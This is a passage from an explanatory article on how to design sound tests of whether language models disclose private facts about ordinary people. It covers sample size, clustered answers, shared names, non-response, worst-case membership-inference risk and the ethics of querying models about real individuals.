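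The real volunteers chose which facts to test, and few chose sensitive ones, so the limits for sensitive facts are much looser. GPT-4o gave none of the four phone numbers and none of the nine medical conditions tested. Even if those few people had been a random sample, the results would be compatible with rates as high as 53 percent for phone numbers and 28 percent for medical conditions.

The usual formula for a margin of error fails when a test finds no leaks. It sets the margin at about twice the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* on either side of *p*, where *p* is the observed leak rate and *n* is the number of people tested. If *p* is zero, the margin is zero too, so the test appears to prove that the model is perfectly safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of interval for any test with fewer than a few hundred data points. When leaks are rare, the formula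 can be unreliable even in much larger tests, because its accuracy depends on the number of leaks as well as the number of people.

Showing that the leak rate is below 0.1 percent requires testing about 3,000 people and finding no leaks. The queries cost little; Pipal and colleagues spent about $28 asking each of two commercial models about roughly 40,000 names. The main difficulty is finding 3,000 people whose private facts the tester can verify.

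Scoring errors also matter more when leaks are rare. If one person in a thousand is exposed and the scoring program wrongly reports a leak for one in a thousand of the others, about half of the reported leaks will be false. With so few reported leaks, a human can and should check them all.

### Fifty answers about one person

Testers often ask many questions about each subject, and answers about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. For example, a model that has memorized someone's personal website may correctly give that person's employer, school and home town. Statisticians call such data clustered, but testers often treat every answer as a separate piece of evidence.

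*GYROval* (2026) cites a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (answers per person − 1).

Here ρ measures how similar the answers about one person are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers about different people, and 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. Suppose a tester asks 50 questions about each of 100 people, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 10.8, so the 5,000 answers are as informative as about 463 independent ones. Adding more questions about the same 100 people can never raise that number above 500. Asking 10 questions about each of 500 people also produces 5,000 answers, but they are as informative as nearly 1,800 independent ones.

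The loss can be large. Żatuchin put each of 120 questions to four assistants five times, which gave 20 answers per question. Answers to the same question had a similarity of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers held only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for clusters can more than triple the margin of error on popular benchmarks. The correction for clustering also becomes unreliable when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the customary minimum. Ten subjects are therefore too few, however much the tester asks about each one.

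Clustering matters most for a claim of no leaks. If 303 randomly chosen people each test three facts and the model gets all 909 wrong, the upper limit on the share of people exposed is still about 1 percent, which is three divided by 303. Dividing three by 909 would give 0.33 percent, but that would be wrong because the test still covers only 303 people.

None of these corrections fixes a bad list of subjects. A margin of error shows how much the result would vary if the tester drew another sample from the same source. For 10,000 Wikipedia biographies, that margin would be very small, but it would be irrelevant to Vorrinaki.

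### Shared names and unfamiliar spellings

Suppose 20 women in Greece are called Maria Papadaki, six of them were born in Heraklion, and a model always gives Heraklion as Maria Papadaki's birthplace. The answer is right for six of the women and wrong for fourteen, and the model may have stored nothing about any of them. A tester who happened to choose one of the six would record a success.

Testing only people with unique names avoids confusing one person with another, but the result then applies only to such people, who are easier for a model or a stranger to single out. A tester who includes shared names should find out how many people have each name and check the model's answer against as many of them as possible. The tester also has to decide whether to sample names or people. In a list of distinct names, Eleni Vorrinaki and Maria Papadaki are equally likely to be selected, although one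 woman is called Eleni Vorrinaki and twenty are called Maria Papadaki. For the results to describe people, Maria Papadaki needs 20 times the weight.

Different names can become identical when written in another alphabet. Pipal and colleagues used a dataset in which the given names of about 30 million Chinese shareholders have just 96,797 distinct spellings in Latin letters. Men and women share many of these spellings. In their sample of 10,000, which deliberately included many ambiguous names, the best a program could do from the spelling alone would be to always choose the more common sex for each spelling, which would be correct for 79.7 percent of the people.

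The same name can also appear in more than one script. A Greek page, for example, would spell Vorrinaki's in Greek letters. A test should therefore use the script and language in which people write about the subject, as well as English, and the baseline has to match in each case. Staufer and colleagues expect models to guess differently about invented people when their names are not in Latin script, partly because the script hints at where someone comes from.

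The program that reads the answers can also fail. Żatuchin put each of his 939 names into a simple sentence and found that his software missed 14.3 percent of them. It missed 4.0 percent of the Baltic names but 33.5 percent of the Dutch ones, including all 67 that contained a lower-case particle. The program he used to match answers against his list could not recognize any name that began with an accented capital, so one car seller in the Baltics scored zero in all 19 answers where the name appeared. In a privacy test, such mistakes would make the people with the least familiar names look safest.

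### People who decline and facts nobody tests

When people can decline to take part, even a random sample becomes a sample of volunteers. Suppose a tester invites 1,000 randomly chosen people, 300 accept, and the model reveals the phone numbers of three of them. The rate among participants is 1 percent. The rate among all 1,000 could be from 0.3 percent, if the model would reveal none of the other 700 people's numbers, to 70.3 percent, if it would reveal all of them.

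The true figure is surely nearer the bottom of that range, but it is hard to say whether the 1 percent is too high or too low. People who guard their privacy may decline and may also have little about themselves online, which would make the participants look more exposed than the public. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may also decline, and a single leak could be disastrous for them. The tester can compare the ages and home regions of those who accepted and those who declined, and weight the results accordingly, but this helps only to the extent that age and region explain who declined.

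Missing answers from the model distort results in a similar way. When Pipal and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer voters' race, it gave a usable answer for only half of them. The voters it labelled "Unknown" were disproportionately older and Black. Using its labels to compare the ages of White and Black voters would have overstated the true gap of 4.3 years by 6.0 years.

Volunteers who choose which facts to test mostly pick harmless ones, so a study needs to sample facts as well as people. It is better to assign each volunteer a few facts at random from a fixed list, let them skip any, and record the skips. If 40 percent skip the question about medical conditions, readers can see how much is missing. The study should report results separately for each fact, because an average over eye colour and phone number doesn't show how much a model reveals about either.

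### Average risk and the most exposed person

The approaches so far aim to measure the average rate or the number of people exposed. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) argues that these are the wrong things to measure, because people care whether a model leaks their own data, not what proportion of other people's data it leaks.

An average over many people can hide the complete exposure of one. An absurd defence called "name and shame" illustrates this. It announces whether one particular person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, but in a test on 1,000 records the defence looks at most 0.1 percentage points worse than perfect, and in a test on a million records the difference practically disappears. Similarly, if the tester in the imaginary country added another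 million people whom the training data never mention, and the model exposed none of them, the average would fall from 0.16 to 0.08 percent, though the same 1,575 people would still be exposed.

Aerni and colleagues' main experiment used membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular item was in a model's training data. The items were 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. When the attacker wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the images that were not in the training data, it correctly identified about 4 percent of those that were. The researchers then measured the risk to each image separately, using 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the photographs. The attacker could identify the most vulnerable image 99.9 percent of the time. The most vulnerable images were odd or mislabelled, such as people labelled "truck" or a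 boat on land.

Training 20,000 models is impractical for most testers, so Aerni and colleagues recommend planting records that imitate the most vulnerable ones. With 500 deliberately mislabelled images and only 64 models, they measured a risk close to that of the worst case. Testing the 500 most vulnerable real images gave a risk of only 63 percent, because so few images were extremely exposed. The planted records must also differ from one another, because a model trained on many images of boats on land learns what such boats look like and no longer has to memorize each image.

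When Aerni and colleagues tested five privacy defences this way, leakage was about ten times higher than in standard tests, and the ranking of the defences changed. But these tests used only photographs. Aerni and colleagues say there is no systematic way yet to find the right records to plant for a given defence, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent of a mislabelled photograph of a truck would be in text, such as a sentence about a dental assistant.

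European law gives some support to measuring the worst case, since it counts a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extraction is insignificant for every person in the training data. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that counting the records an attacker can identify with confidence fits the GDPR's standard of means "reasonably likely" to be used. This count is a better measure than average accuracy, but it is the same one that gave 4 percent for the photographs, so it can still be low when one person is at 99.9 percent.

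There are also good reasons to report the average. A regulator with a limited budget needs to know whether a problem affects 50 people or 50,000. The worst case also tends to get worse as a test includes more people, so it is hard to compare between studies of different sizes. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a membership inference attack threatens privacy only if its conclusion is unequivocal, which is rare. It also argues that judging models mainly by these attacks can exaggerate the danger and lead developers to give up accuracy for little benefit, though it accepts that some records may remain vulnerable.

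The two targets require different subjects. A random sample of 303 people from the imaginary country has a 3 percent chance of including anyone from the most exposed group, so it is a poor way to look for the worst case. A deliberate search for the worst case would find the 100 people with 100,000 mentions but reveal nothing about the 990 who have two. For ordinary people, it is more useful to ask who is most exposed among those with few mentions. Answering that takes a large random sample to estimate how many people are exposed, and planted records with few copies to measure how severe the exposure is.

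### Whether testing private people exposes them

A test can cause the harm it is meant to measure. To ask a commercial model about Vorrinaki, the tester has to send her name to the company that runs the model. If the model answers correctly, the tester learns something private about her, and publishing the answer as an example would spread it further.

Asking for consent deals with part of this objection. Participants can decide whether the knowledge is worth the risk, and the tester can ask beforehand whether they want to hear about anything alarming. But participants can't consent for the other people a fact concerns. Six of Staufer and Morehouse's volunteers tested a child's name, and ten tested their mother's. The volunteers also promised not to look up other people, but a website can't enforce that.

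Subjects who check the model's answers on their own computers don't have to send the true values to the researchers. The volunteers' tool worked this way, though the model's provider still received their names and the first letters of the answers. Running the model on the tester's own computer avoids sending that information to a provider, but a test of a local model cannot show what a commercial assistant would disclose. Pipal and colleagues ran one of their three models locally and sent the names of nearly 20,000 voters to the other two, which were commercial.

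Testers can also publish only totals. Maricato masked every address and phone number he extracted and released no raw data. Small totals protect people poorly, though. The volunteers' results include a row for "place of detention", which only one person tested. Combining such rows would be safer. Withholding the raw answers also makes errors harder for outsiders to find, so a second team should be able to check those answers under the same duty of confidentiality.

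Tests on public registers raise the question of whether researchers need consent. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (2026), a study of North Carolina voter rolls, did not involve contacting or profiling anyone. Its author judged the work exempt from ethical review under American rules for research on public information, though no institution confirmed this. That reasoning is weaker for a test that takes a voter's name from the register and asks an assistant for the voter's employer, phone number and medical history. Although the name was already public, the test may assemble a profile that did not exist before.

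For his list of professionals, Żatuchin relied on the GDPR's provision for legitimate interests. He included only people whose LinkedIn profiles presented them to potential clients, and kept the link to each profile so that he could remove anyone who asked. This is reasonable for estate agents who want customers to find them, but it would be much harder to defend for Vorrinaki, who has published nothing about herself to attract anyone.

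Asking everyone for consent protects the subjects, but the most cautious people can decline, which leaves them out of the results. Leaving private people out of tests would protect them only from testers, since strangers can still ask a chatbot about them without any ethical review. The most defensible course is probably to choose people from a register, ask their permission before sending their names anywhere, and use invented people for any question that doesn't require real ones.

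### What a study has to state

Staufer and colleagues recommend that an audit define which associations it covers and what its outputs can prove, and record how and when it queried the model. A study that makes a claim about the public also has to state:

- the population it describes, the list it drew from, and who is missing from that list;
- each subject's chance of selection, and the weights that follow from it;
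- how many people it invited, how many accepted, and how the two groups differed;
- who chose the facts, how often subjects skipped each one, and the result for each fact;
- how many mentions the subjects had, in which dataset, and how it handled shared names and other scripts;
- what counted as a leak, how it verified the truth, and what the model scored on comparable people it had no information about;
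- the number of people exposed as well as the number of correct answers, with a margin of error that treats each person as one cluster;
- the leak rate for the most exposed subjects in each group, without details that would identify them;
- if it found no leaks, the highest rate that it could have missed.
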